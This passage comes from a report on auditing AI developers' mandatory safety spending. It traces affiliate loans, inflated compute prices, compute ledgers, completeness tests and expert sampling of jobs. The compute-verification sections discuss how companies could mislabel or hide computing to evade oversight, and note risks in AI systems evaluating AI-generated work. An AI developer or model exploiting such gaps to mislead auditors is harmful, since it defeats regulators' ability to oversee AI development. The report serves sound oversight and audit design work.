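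The loans came to 8.1% of listed companies' total assets and 15.9% of shareholders' equity from 1996 to 2004, according to *Protecting the Giant Pandas*, a later study of press censorship that uses the same measure. The borrowers typically repaid neither principal nor interest. Companies with the largest balances were significantly more likely to make large losses and become candidates for delisting within two years. The loans may not have caused all of that damage, since a failing company also has trouble collecting ordinary debts, and an owner might take more from a company already failing.

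The measure also has a weakness, because other receivables can include harmless items such as deposits and advances to staff. *Protecting the Giant Pandas* classifies companies in the top fifth as having a tunnelling problem, but any ranking has a top fifth, even if nobody has stolen anything. Jiang, Rao and Yue (2015) avoided this problem in *Tunneling through Non-Operational Fund Occupancy* by using companies' mandatory disclosures of the sums that controlling shareholders had taken without any matching business transaction. They found that the affected companies' performance and valuations improved after regulators cracked down.

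The crackdown took years, even though the balances appeared in published accounts, where journalists could find them. The securities regulator started asking companies to stop in 2001. In 2006, eight government ministries declared the practice criminal, and the authorities began arresting top managers of controlling shareholders that had failed to clear their debts. One difficulty was that the state controlled many of the companies, including 59% of those with the most serious problems. National newspapers also published fewer stories about tunnelling at state-owned companies than at comparable private ones, which *Protecting the Giant Pandas* attributes to censorship. So making D publish its balances with S would achieve little unless somebody could force S to do the work or return the money.

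Lending to an affiliate is not always abusive. *Entrusted Loans*, by Allen, Qian and colleagues, studied loans that Chinese companies with access to cheap capital make to companies without it. Affiliates paid much lower interest than unaffiliated borrowers, but stock market reactions suggested that lenders were fairly compensated in both cases. In *Who gains from credit granted between firms?*, He, Lu and Ongena examined 719 loans between companies from 2005 to 2012 and found that, on average, lenders' share prices fell when the loans were announced and borrowers' rose. Investors may have suspected a bad deal or concluded that the lender had run out of worthwhile projects.

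A fair interest rate on the loan to P would matter to S's creditors, but it wouldn't help D meet its floor, because the loan isn't research.

### Profit shocks in India

Owners can also move profits between companies without leaving a large unpaid balance. *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2002) describes a way to detect this from ordinary accounts. Suppose a family controls two companies but owns 50% of one and only 10% of the other. The family gains by moving profit from the second company to the first and has no reason to move it the other way. When the second company has a good year, its profit should rise by less than expected, and some of the missing money should appear in the first.

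To test this, Bertrand and colleagues needed changes in profit that a company had not caused itself. They used the fortunes of its industry:

predicted profit = company's assets × return on assets of the other companies in its industry

Bertrand and colleagues compared predicted with actual profits in about 18,600 annual records of Indian companies from 1989 to 1999. Roughly 7,500 of the records came from companies in business groups. If a company had assets of 1 billion rupees and its industry's return rose from 10% to 12%, its predicted profit rose by 20 million rupees.

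For every extra rupee of predicted profit, independent companies' actual profit rose by about 1.05 rupees and group companies' by about 0.75. Group companies kept more of the gain if their directors, who often represented the controlling family, owned more of the shares. The average group company's profit also rose by 0.011 rupees for each extra rupee of profit predicted for the rest of its group. In a typical group of 15 companies, these increases account for about 61% of the money missing from group companies' profits.

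The gains came from companies in which directors owned relatively little. Insurance should move money in both directions, so this counts against the most obvious innocent explanation, that group companies were insuring each other against bad years. However, the companies with the highest director ownership did not gain significantly more from the rest of the group than other group companies.

The missing profit was lost mainly through what the study calls non-operating items, which include interest, bad-debt write-offs and one-off charges. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that transfer prices were not an important channel. If that is right, an auditor could find nothing wrong with any of S's prices and still miss money that S lent to P and then wrote off as a bad debt.

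Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, dispute these findings. They point out that the database at the time left out companies that had failed, and their own sample for the same years has more than 47,000 records. They reproduced the difference between group and independent companies, but it was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the similarity of each company's results from one year to the next. Many companies had also not disclosed who owned their shares. When Siegel and Choudhury repeated the ownership tests with data from the period, the results were materially different.

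The original pattern may also have an innocent explanation. Independent companies more often resold finished goods, while group companies more often manufactured complex products. When demand rose, group companies had to spend more on energy, marketing and repairs, so they kept less of the extra revenue as profit.

One of Siegel and Choudhury's examples is less convincing. In 2004, profit before interest, tax and depreciation was 47% of sales at Gujarat NRE Coke, an independent coal company, and 4% at Himadri, which belonged to a group. Siegel and Choudhury point to Himadri's higher energy costs, which resulted from its more varied products. But energy cost Himadri only about 7% of its sales, so the higher costs explain only a small part of the 43-point gap.

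Their broader explanation could still account for the non-operating result. Bertrand and colleagues counted sales minus materials, energy and wages as operating profit, and treated everything else as non-operating. The non-operating category averaged about −16% of assets, so it probably included ordinary costs such as marketing and repairs. Siegel and Choudhury found that these costs rose faster at group companies. The Indian evidence is therefore too uncertain to show that business groups in general took money from outside shareholders.

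There are too few AI developers to repeat the study, but an auditor can apply the same idea to one company. If D pays S an extra $100 million for safety research, S's research costs should eventually rise by about the same amount. If they rise by only $60 million, the auditor should trace where the other $40 million went. Siegel and Choudhury's criticism applies here, because S may have had a legitimate reason to spend the money on something else first, such as recruiting.

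### When the money is mixed

D's money is harder to follow if S keeps it in the same account as other money. Suppose S deposits D's $200 million, adds $100 million of its own and then spends $250 million on unrelated business. The account still holds $50 million, but bank records cannot show whose money is left.

Courts face this question when somebody mixes money held for another person with their own. They have developed several rules, which give different answers:

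| Rule | Assumption | D's money left in the account |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | S spent the oldest deposits first | $0 |
| Proportional | Each payment came from both sources in proportion | $33 million |
| Own money first | S spent its own money before D's | $50 million |

Courts often apply the last rule against someone who misused the money, so that person cannot claim to have spent the victim's share and kept their own. Under the related lowest intermediate balance rule, D's claim stays at $50 million even if S later receives $400 million from other customers, because the new deposits did not come from D. S could restore D's share only by deliberately putting the money back.

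These rules settle competing claims to what remains, but they don't establish which dollar paid for which research project. An auditor can still use the lowest balance as a test without choosing a rule. If S still owed D $200 million of work in October and had only $50 million in all its accounts, it must have used at least $150 million for something else. But a balance that never fell below $200 million wouldn't show that the money was reserved for D's work, because S might have been relying on the same cash to meet its promises to several customers.

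### FTX and Alameda

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed to keep its customers' money away from Alameda Research, an affiliated trading firm. Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both companies. Before FTX had its own bank account, customers wired dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX added the amounts to their balances in its database. Customers could see the correct balance while Alameda spent the cash. FTX's software also let Alameda's trading account fall below zero without triggering the automatic sale of holdings that other customers faced.

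When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that she prepared seven versions of its balance sheet for a lender and that the version the lender received concealed what Alameda had borrowed from FTX's customers. The lender could not have relied on FTX to confirm the balance, because Bankman-Fried controlled both companies. To check the balance, an outsider would have needed bank records and FTX's underlying database.

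FTX's bankruptcy plan later promised most customers more than their accounts had been worth when the exchange collapsed. The estate raised part of the money by selling assets that had risen in value, including a stake in Anthropic. That recovery did not undo the misuse. Similarly, if P invested D's $200 million well and returned $220 million, D would still have gone without the research in the meantime.

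### Ring-fences

A ring-fence is a set of rules that keeps a company's money and assets from being used by its affiliates. The cheapest kind is a separate bank account. It keeps the money from being mixed with other funds, but the same managers may still be able to withdraw it. In 2011 the broker MF Global used money from its customers' separate accounts to cover its own cash shortages, which left the accounts about $1.6 billion short.

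A restricted trust puts money under someone else's control. American nuclear plant operators, for example, put money for dismantling their reactors into trusts, and trustees release it for that purpose. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules bar these trusts from investing in securities of the operator or its affiliates. A safety trust with the same restriction could not lend to P.

US banking law limits a bank's dealings with its affiliates because the government insures bank deposits, and an owner could otherwise use the bank to support the rest of the group at the public's risk. Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act limits a bank's loans to any one affiliate, along with certain other dealings such as buying its assets, to 10% of the bank's capital and surplus. The limit for all affiliates together is 20%. Loans need collateral worth between 100% and 130% of the amount lent, depending on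 its type, and an affiliate's own shares do not qualify. Section 23B requires terms at least as favourable to the bank as those of a comparable deal with an unrelated company. The Federal Reserve's Regulation W sets out the details and exemptions.

If S were a bank with $400 million of capital and surplus, it could lend P at most $40 million. P would have to pledge $52 million worth of shares if it used stock in an unrelated company as collateral. The $200 million loan would be five times the limit. Routing it through an unrelated middleman would not avoid the limit, because the law treats a loan to anyone as a loan to an affiliate to the extent that the affiliate gets the proceeds.

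Regulators can relax limits on lending to affiliates under pressure. In August 2007, as credit markets seized up, the Federal Reserve let Citigroup's and Bank of America's banks each lend up to $25 billion to affiliated brokerages. An AI developer would be most likely to ask for a similar exemption when its group was short of cash, which is also when safety money would be most at risk. A safety regulator could ban loans from the safety budget to affiliates altogether, because that budget exists to pay for research and lending is not part of its purpose, as it is for a bank.

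### A safety account at an AI developer

Suppose D had to put its safety budget into a trust, and an independent trustee paid suppliers only for completed work. An auditor could see when D deposited the money, who received it and how much remained. S would never have $200 million of unearned cash to lend. If D went bankrupt, a properly drafted trust would also protect the remaining money from D's creditors.

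Paying only for completed work would be hard on small independent laboratories, which may need money before they can hire anyone. The trustee could therefore allow advances for up to three months' work, which would be at most $125 million on S's $500 million contract. The trustee could also require S to keep the advance in a separate account, since ring-fencing D's money is of limited use if the protection ends when S receives it.

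The trust would add costs. If D deposited $2.0 billion in January and spent it evenly over the year, the account would hold an average of $1.0 billion. If D paid three percentage points more to borrow than the trust earned, holding that balance would cost D $30 million a year. Quarterly deposits of $500 million would reduce the average balance to $250 million and the cost to $7.5 million.

The account could not show whether the research was useful, or whether it was safety research at all. It also would not reveal inflated prices like those of D's other affiliate, C, because a trustee who checked only that C had supplied the computing hours would pay the bill. C could then lend its excess profit to P without going through the trust. The account would not record work that D did on its own machines, because no payment would pass through it, and it could not show whether D would have bought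 the same research without a floor.

### Developer D's balance with S

D's auditor compares the two companies' books and finds the $200 million of work that S still owes. S's bank records show the transfer to P, and the loan agreement has no interest rate or repayment date. Payroll and project records support the other $300 million. Assuming S charged D only what that research cost, the auditor accepts that amount.

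| D's payment to S | Amount | Counts toward this year's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Research completed, at cost | $300 million | Yes |
| Unspent money lent to P | $200 million | No |
| Total | $500 million | $300 million |

This reduces D's safety spending from $2.0 billion to $1.8 billion, or 18% of its total research and development spending, even if the auditor accepts every other charge. The $200 million meets all four parts of the test for misallocation because D had received no work for it by the end of the year.

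D might reply that P can and will repay the loan whenever S needs the money. That would make the research more likely to happen eventually, but it still would not have been done in the year that has ended. If P repays the loan in February and S completes the research by June, D can count the $200 million toward the new year's floor, provided it removes the sum from the report for the earlier year. Meanwhile, P has had the use of the money without paying interest, which at a rate of 5% would be worth $10 million over a full year.

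The auditor should also check whether D made a similar advance the year before. If D had already claimed $100 million that year for research that S completed this year, only $200 million of the $300 million would be new.

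## Tracking computing time and classifying its use

An auditor who has traced every dollar between Developer D and its affiliates may still miss misallocation, because one company can use another's computing time without paying for it or recording a debt. Suppose D pays its affiliate C $4.00 an hour for 300 million accelerator-hours of safety work. Engineers at another affiliate, S, log in through D's account and use 30 million of those hours to build a product for S's own customers. C's invoice and D's payment are both genuine, and S's use of the hours changes no intercompany balance. S has received $120 million of computing time that D reports as safety spending.

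A developer can also redirect computing time much faster than money. Within an hour, the same chip can run a test of a model for dangerous behaviour, then part of a training run for a more capable model, then a service that answers customers' questions. C's invoice would show one hour of use without separating these purposes. To find out what the hour was for, an auditor needs a compute ledger, which records the jobs each chip ran, how long they took and who ran them.

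Developers already have much of this information in their schedulers, the programs that assign jobs to chips. But engineers label jobs for their own convenience, and a company may delete old logs to save space. Unless the rule requires D and C to keep proper records from the start of the year, an auditor who arrives after year-end may find millions of hours logged under names like "test-7" that don't show what the time was used for.

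### Verified compute allocation disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, AI Futures Project, 2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen described how this could work. Both proposals are mainly meant to verify that a company has slowed its capability research, so an auditor of safety spending would have to adapt the method.

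The company would first log every job, with its chip type, its running time and some details that depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and data; the AI agent that started the job; any jobs or agents it started in turn |
| Running models for customers | Customer's account, model and amount of text; whether the company later trains on the results |
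| Running models for staff | Account, model and amount of text; any research jobs that followed |
| Monitoring | Owner, model and amount of text; the jobs it monitored |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many jobs. If a safety researcher asks an agent to investigate a flaw and the agent launches a large training run, an auditor can use the link to trace the run back to that request. The links from monitoring jobs would also help an auditor divide the cost of monitoring among safety, capability research and customers.

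The log would include the text that models process, except where a customer's contract forbids the developer to keep it. An auditor could not read those customers' jobs but could check that the customers had paid. To detect misuse by affiliates, D's log would need two more fields, one for the company that employs the job's owner and one for the company that received the results. Those fields would have revealed S's 30 million hours.

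Next, the company would convert its hours to a single unit, such as the time an Nvidia H100 chip would have needed, because newer chips do more work in an hour. The conversion ratio can greatly change safety's share of the total. Suppose a developer uses 60 million H100 hours for safety and 40 million hours on newer chips for capability research. If it counts each newer chip as two H100s, safety's share is 43%. If it counts each as four, the share is 27%. A developer might be able to defend either ratio, since a newer chip's advantage varies with the job. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish the ratios they use.

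The company would then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, partly with AI systems and partly by hand. It would also estimate its idle time, including time lost to breakdowns, spare chips held to replace broken ones, and new equipment not yet in use.

Finally, it would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had not classed as capability research, with larger projects more likely to appear.

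Thirty descriptions are too few for a precise estimate. If a quarter of them were capability research, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. A year of reports would contain 780 descriptions, which would reduce the margin to about 3 points if every sample were independent. The real improvement would be smaller because the same large projects would appear repeatedly.

Anthropic estimates that safety takes 6% of its research computing, and it plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor this and other measurements. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had started working with such evaluators, but this is not an audit of the 6% estimate.

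Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They base this figure on reasoning about a proposed system, not on a trial, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. Lifland rates his confidence in the broader case for these disclosures as "medium".

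An error of 6% would also matter more for a safety floor than for a limit on capability research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a report, capability research takes 64% of computing power and other research takes 4%. If the error is 6% of all computing power, the true share for capability research could be between 58% and 70%, which is still a useful estimate. The true share for other research could be between zero and 10%, so a reader could not tell from the report whether the company had met even a 5% safety floor.

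Dean and Larsen worry most about companies leaving computing power out of the ledger and mislabelling capability research. Both can distort a report even if nobody decides to lie, since a company under pressure to reach a target will tend to resolve doubtful cases in its own favour. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither. This would give the company's executives a reason to check, because they would be responsible if the statement were false.

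Outside computing power is a particular concern in a corporate group, where several companies may own machines. Suppose a developer reports 1.5 billion computing hours, of which 300 million, or 20%, went to safety. If it also used 500 million hours on an affiliate's machines for other work and left them out of the report, safety's actual share was 15%.

### The completeness test

An auditor can look for missing jobs by comparing the ledger with the total computing the chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. An inspector establishes how much computing power an organisation used, then checks how much of it the declared jobs explain, ideally 100%. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use the same method to prove that it ran no forbidden jobs in a data centre, by showing that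 verified jobs took up the whole capacity.

C rents chips to D in a data centre that has 50,000 of them, while D does most of its other research elsewhere. A year has 8,760 hours, so the auditor can calculate:

| C's data centre | Accelerator-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (50,000 × 8,760) | 438 million | 100% |
| Billed to D as safety | 300 million | 68.5% |
| Billed to other work | 100 million | 22.8% |
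| Recorded as idle | 20 million | 4.6% |
| Unexplained | 18 million | 4.1% |

The unexplained hours are equivalent to about 2,050 chips running all year. There may be an innocent explanation. If 4,110 of the chips arrived on July 1, their absence for the first half of the year would account for the whole gap. It is also possible that C doesn't bill for jobs that crash, or that it recorded too little idle time.

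If an affiliate used the 18 million hours without paying, D's claim could be too high even though C never billed D for those hours. Suppose C calculated its cost of $2.00 an hour by dividing $800 million by the 400 million hours it billed. Dividing by all 418 million hours its chips ran gives about $1.91. Under a rule that counts affiliates' supplies at cost, the most D could claim for its 300 million hours would fall by about $26 million.

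The total can also be too high. If C's bills and idle time came to 450 million hours, C must have billed at least 12 million hours that its chips could not have supplied, perhaps by charging two customers for the same time. The auditor can detect this only by seeing C's bills to all its customers. C could replace the names of unrelated customers with codes, as long as the auditor can confirm that none of them is an affiliate.

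According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies' existing records cover the main information that a regulator would need to monitor computing. These records would be the most useful for closing the gap at C:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Delivery notes and serial numbers | How many chips C had, and from what date |
| Scheduler logs | Which account ran each job, and on which chips |
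| Bills to every customer | Whether C sold an hour twice or gave it away |
| Repair records | When chips were out of service |
| Electricity readings | Whether supposedly idle chips were working |
| S's product and research records | Whether S did work for which it never bought computing |

The auditor should get records from outside the group where possible. The chip maker can confirm what it delivered, and the power company can confirm how much electricity C used. C's scheduler logs are weaker evidence because D's owner controls C.

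Hours are an imperfect measure of work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a job may use from less than 1% to about 90% of a chip's calculating capacity. If D's safety team reserved thousands of chips and left them almost unused, the ledger would still balance. Very low use can be normal for some kinds of work, but an auditor should ask about it, especially if it becomes more common near the end of the year.

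Counting calculations instead of hours would create a different problem, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration would be honest but would omit a third of the operations. Hours are a better unit for the completeness test, and C also bills in hours.

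The test covers only the chips on the auditor's list. To look for others, the auditor can compare the developer's total with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that a developer may own far less computing power than it uses, because some developers rent most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in a common unit. These estimates are too rough to reveal 18 million missing hours, but if a developer reported half of what Epoch estimated, an auditor would have good reason to look for more data centres.

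A ledger can also balance even if every label in it is wrong. S's 30 million hours would pass the completeness test because C billed them to D as safety.

### Hardware and cryptographic checks

Researchers are developing ways to check computing jobs without relying on the owner's logs. Most of this work is for treaties between rival countries that might suspect each other of falsifying records. An auditor who doubted both D's and C's logs would have a similar problem.

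Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job and see whether the result matches. They could also use sensors outside the chips to measure physical signals, then check whether the declared jobs explain them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Inspectors could use the recordings to check what the chips had done, without both sides having to trust the same processor.

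Cryptographic methods could reveal less of the developer's confidential work. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would struggle to defeat such methods without physically tampering with their own data centres.

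Software can also guess the kind of computing job from its pattern of activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that this software can distinguish AI training from other work when the cloud company cooperates. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their jobs, and it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training across several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about detecting customers who split or change jobs to avoid regulation. Their method relies on information that cloud companies could realistically collect.

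Forecasts of when these tools would be ready have varied. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated that it would take less than a year. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judged that inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of computing power then or in the near future. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) was still proposing a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote on December 1 that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. David says he is not an expert, but the working paper also gives the impression that the field is still choosing its methods.

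D's auditor doesn't need most of them, because a regulator can require D and C to open their data centres, keep their logs and let staff speak freely. One country cannot easily demand this of another. The AI Futures Project also expects auditors with extensive access inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, to be enough for domestic rules.

Even with the technical methods, someone would still have to do the hardest part of a safety audit, which is deciding whether a program was safety research. A perfect cryptographic proof could establish only that D ran a particular program on particular data for 10,000 hours.

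### Where safety ends and capability begins

Suppose researchers train a model to notice its own mistakes. The training makes the model less likely to give dangerous advice, but it also makes the model better at programming, so D can sell it for more. Neither the code nor the researchers' intentions will show how much of the training was safety work.

Dean and Larsen would count the whole job as capability research. They concede that capability research is hard to define precisely, but argue that the exact boundary is not very important if a company cannot use its other research to advance capability by much. That is reasonable for a limit on capability research, but under a required minimum for safety research, whether a developer has broken the law can depend on the boundary.

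*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) offers a more detailed definition. Westover and Sheffield want it to work even when companies redescribe their projects to avoid the capability label, and want reasonable experts to agree on most cases. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also treat jobs that need little computing power as negligible.

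A strict definition of safety work is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but it excludes some useful work. A developer might drop projects that combine safety with other goals in favor of purer safety projects that are less relevant to its actual models. Regulators could set a lower minimum to allow for the excluded work, but they would need to know how much of it there was.

If their definition proves too difficult to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest a simpler fallback in which the regulator drops the exemption for safety research and counts that research as capability work. A limit on capability research would still work under that rule and would become stricter, but a safety floor would not work because none of the developer's own research could count toward it.

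Regulators could also ask experts to review a sample of jobs. The AI Futures Project considers a version of this competitive with its preferred approach. Auditors would check that the developer had used the computing power for safety research and estimate how much it could gain by putting any capability discoveries into its leading models. The government would adjust the floor based on that estimate.

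The reviewers' time would be a minor expense. If two experts each spent four hours on each of 200 jobs, they would need 1,600 hours, less than one person's working year, to check machine time that D paid $1.2 billion for. A more serious problem is that the experts would see the developer's most valuable secrets. The AI Futures Project points out that AI systems could help with confidential audits because their memories can be erased afterwards. But Business Today reported that Anthropic has acknowledged risks in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, so people should recheck some of the results.

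Experts may also disagree, and a high rate of agreement can be misleading. If two reviewers each labelled a random quarter of the jobs as capability research, they would agree on 62.5% of the jobs by chance (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement on 80% would be slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. An auditor should therefore report how often the reviewers disagreed and how much the result depends on those cases.

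The AI Futures Project's preferred rule avoids most of this judgment by making a developer publish the work it does on its safety machines. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold particular details, but the auditors would have full access to the job records and would be instructed to make sure that any capability progress was published.

Publishing research on ways to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers if the developer has not yet fixed those safeguards. Publication also works less well against an affiliate than against a developer competing with rivals. If S used D's machines to adapt a model to its own customers' records, the published code might be of little use to anyone else, and S would still have the product. A paper does not show how many computing hours the research took, so an auditor would still have to match it to the ledger.

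Expert review is the best basis for an audit like D's because it is the only approach here that estimates how many hours D mislabelled. A strict definition could settle the cases on which reviewers disagree, and D could publish whatever is safe to publish. A developer could still mislead the reviewers through its records, so they should also speak to the people who ran the jobs.

### Developer D's sample

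D's auditor cannot examine every job in 300 million hours, so the auditor picks 200 of those hours at random and reviews the job that was running in each. A job that used twice as many hours is twice as likely to be in the sample. A few jobs can use most of the machine time. If D ran 10,000 jobs and the largest 100 used half of the hours, a sample of 200 jobs drawn at random from a list would include only about two of those 100. With sampling by hours, about half of the 200 sampled hours would come from them.

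For each job, two experts read the code, the original plan and the results, and check what D did with the model afterwards. They also look up who employed the job's owner, in case another company was using D's computing hours. They count a mixed job as safety work if safety was its main purpose. They find that 50 of the 200 jobs, or 25%, were capability work.

The sample might have been unrepresentative by chance. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* jobs, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

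1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 200, the margin is 6 percentage points, so the range is about 19% to 31%. The auditor applies these shares to all 300 million hours:

| Capability share | Accepted safety hours | Value at C's price ($4.00) | Value at C's cost ($2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (low end) | 243 million | $972 million | $486 million |
| 25% (estimate) | 225 million | $900 million | $450 million |
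| 31% (high end) | 207 million | $828 million | $414 million |

If the auditor accepts C's price and every other charge, removing the 75 million hours of capability work reduces D's safety spending by $300 million to $1.7 billion, or 17% of research and development spending. D would miss its 20% floor even at the low end of the range.

If D's rule also counts affiliates' supplies at cost, D can claim only $450 million of the $1.2 billion it paid C, a reduction of $750 million. Adding the $300 million for capability work to the $600 million that the price test removes by itself would overstate the reduction as $900 million, because the excess price of the 75 million hours would be deducted twice.

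A larger sample would narrow the range, but the auditor would have to review 800 jobs to halve the margin to 3 points. Examining all the largest jobs and sampling the rest would narrow it with fewer reviews. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly suggests that inspectors looking for capability research start with the jobs using the most computing power. If 100 jobs used half of D's hours, the auditor could review all of them and 100 of the smaller ones. With the same 25% share among the smaller jobs, the margin would fall to about 4 points without increasing the number of reviews.

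The range does not allow for mistakes by the experts. Suppose they mislabel 10% of safety jobs as capability work and 10% of capability jobs as safety work. If the true capability share is *t*, they will report a capability share of 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*). A reported share of 25% then means a true share of about 19%, because there are more safety jobs to mislabel. The auditor can estimate the error rate by giving some of the jobs to a second pair of experts who have not seen the first pair's answers.

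How mixed jobs are classified could matter even more. Suppose another 30 of the 200 jobs served both safety and capability research, and the experts accepted them as mainly safety work. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, 80 of the 200 jobs, or 40%, would count as capability research. D could then claim only 180 million hours, worth $360 million at C's cost. The rule therefore has to define mixed work before the year begins, so that D can plan its research and neither side can choose a definition after seeing the sample.

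## Who audits, what they may see and what follows a finding

Developer D's auditor has so far seen every record the tests required, including affiliate C's equipment costs and affiliate S's bank statements. No AI law in force gives an auditor the right to see that much. Whoever writes a safety floor would have to create that right and decide how thorough the audit should be and what happens when a developer fails it.

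### Three levels of assurance

American accountants can report on a figure like D's $2.0 billion in three ways. An examination gives reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty. A review gives limited assurance and relies mainly on questioning managers and looking for implausible figures. With agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out specific checks that the client, and sometimes a regulator, has accepted in advance, and gives no overall opinion.

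| Level | Work on D's safety budget | What the auditor could state |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Test prices, trace balances, sample computing jobs, confirm facts with outsiders | D's report is (or isn't) accurate in all material respects |
| Limited assurance | Compare the totals with last year's and ask managers about anything odd | Nothing came to light that would require a material change |
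| Agreed-upon procedures | Compare 100 of S's invoices with its contract | 97 invoices matched and three did not |

A review would probably have missed most of D's problems. The reviewer might have asked about C's price, but would not normally have obtained the bank records showing that S had lent $200 million to P, the group's parent. Agreed-upon procedures would have uncovered the loan only if somebody had thought to include a check of S's bank balance.

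Examinations and reviews also need criteria precise enough that another competent auditor would reach a similar conclusion. OpenAI's 20% pledge lacked such criteria because the company never specified what counted toward it or when. An accountant could still have reported how many computing hours OpenAI's Superalignment team received each quarter and let readers judge whether they fulfilled the pledge.

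A regulator could therefore begin with agreed-upon procedures while developers build their records, and require an examination once the definitions are settled. It should also require auditors to name the level in their reports, because a developer could otherwise describe any of the three as an independent check.

### When the evidence is at the affiliate

Suppose D's auditor could see only D's own records. The auditor would still catch some of the problems:

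| Problem in D's safety budget | Main evidence | Visible from D's records? |
|---|---|---|
| C charges $1.50 an hour more than the market price | D's contract and outside prices | Yes, if a comparable price exists |
| C earns a further $0.50 an hour in ordinary profit | C's cost records | No |
| D charges safety too much overhead | D's cost pool and timesheets | Yes |
| S lends $200 million of D's advance to P | S's bank and payroll records | No |
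| C's chips run 18 million unexplained hours | C's job logs and bills to other customers | No |

D's managers could truthfully say they had handed over everything they had. Regulators in other industries have dealt with this problem in three ways.

The most direct way to see an affiliate's records is through a legal power that covers the whole group. Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can examine the books of a utility's holding company and its other subsidiaries if those books are relevant to the utility's costs and necessary to protect customers. State regulators can also get such records, but they must need them for their work and request them in writing, describing them in reasonable detail. Some groups are exempt. With a similar power, a safety regulator could ask C directly what it paid for its chips.

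Government contract auditors get their access mainly from an audit clause in the contract. If the government pays a contractor's costs, its auditors can examine any records needed to check those costs. The contractor must put the same clause into many of its larger subcontracts, but generally not into those with a fixed price set by competition. Courts have also limited these auditors' powers. In 1988 a federal appeals court refused to let the Defense Contract Audit Agency subpoena a shipbuilder's internal audits, although it later allowed the agency to obtain the company's tax returns and financial records.

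When a hospital buys services worth $10,000 or more over 12 months, it cannot claim the cost from Medicare unless the contract lets the government inspect the supplier's books for four years afterwards. If the supplier passes work worth that much to a related company, their contract must allow the same access to the related company's books.

Medicare's method would suit AI safety budgets best, because it works even when the regulator has no legal power over the affiliate. If S were in another country and refused to open its books, a regulator could decline to count D's $500 million. The rule would have to cover more than Medicare's, though, because S's loan to P is not a contract for services. It could apply to every affiliate that received money or machine time from the safety budget, directly or through an intermediary.

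### What AI law and practice provide

Although no AI law or agreement in place in December 2026 sets a minimum for safety spending, some of them provide for outside auditors.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their risk frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in July 2025 California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before passing the bill. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Affiliates matter in SB 53 mainly for deciding which developers count as large. Some duties apply only if a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

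In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. The first, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register and to disclose in the audit report any material gaps in evidence or access. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's attestation standards, which include all three levels of assurance. The second, SB 813, creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but a court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from a model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor Gavin Newsom later moved the opening of the register from 2029 to 2027 and asked for advice on placing verifiers inside AI companies.

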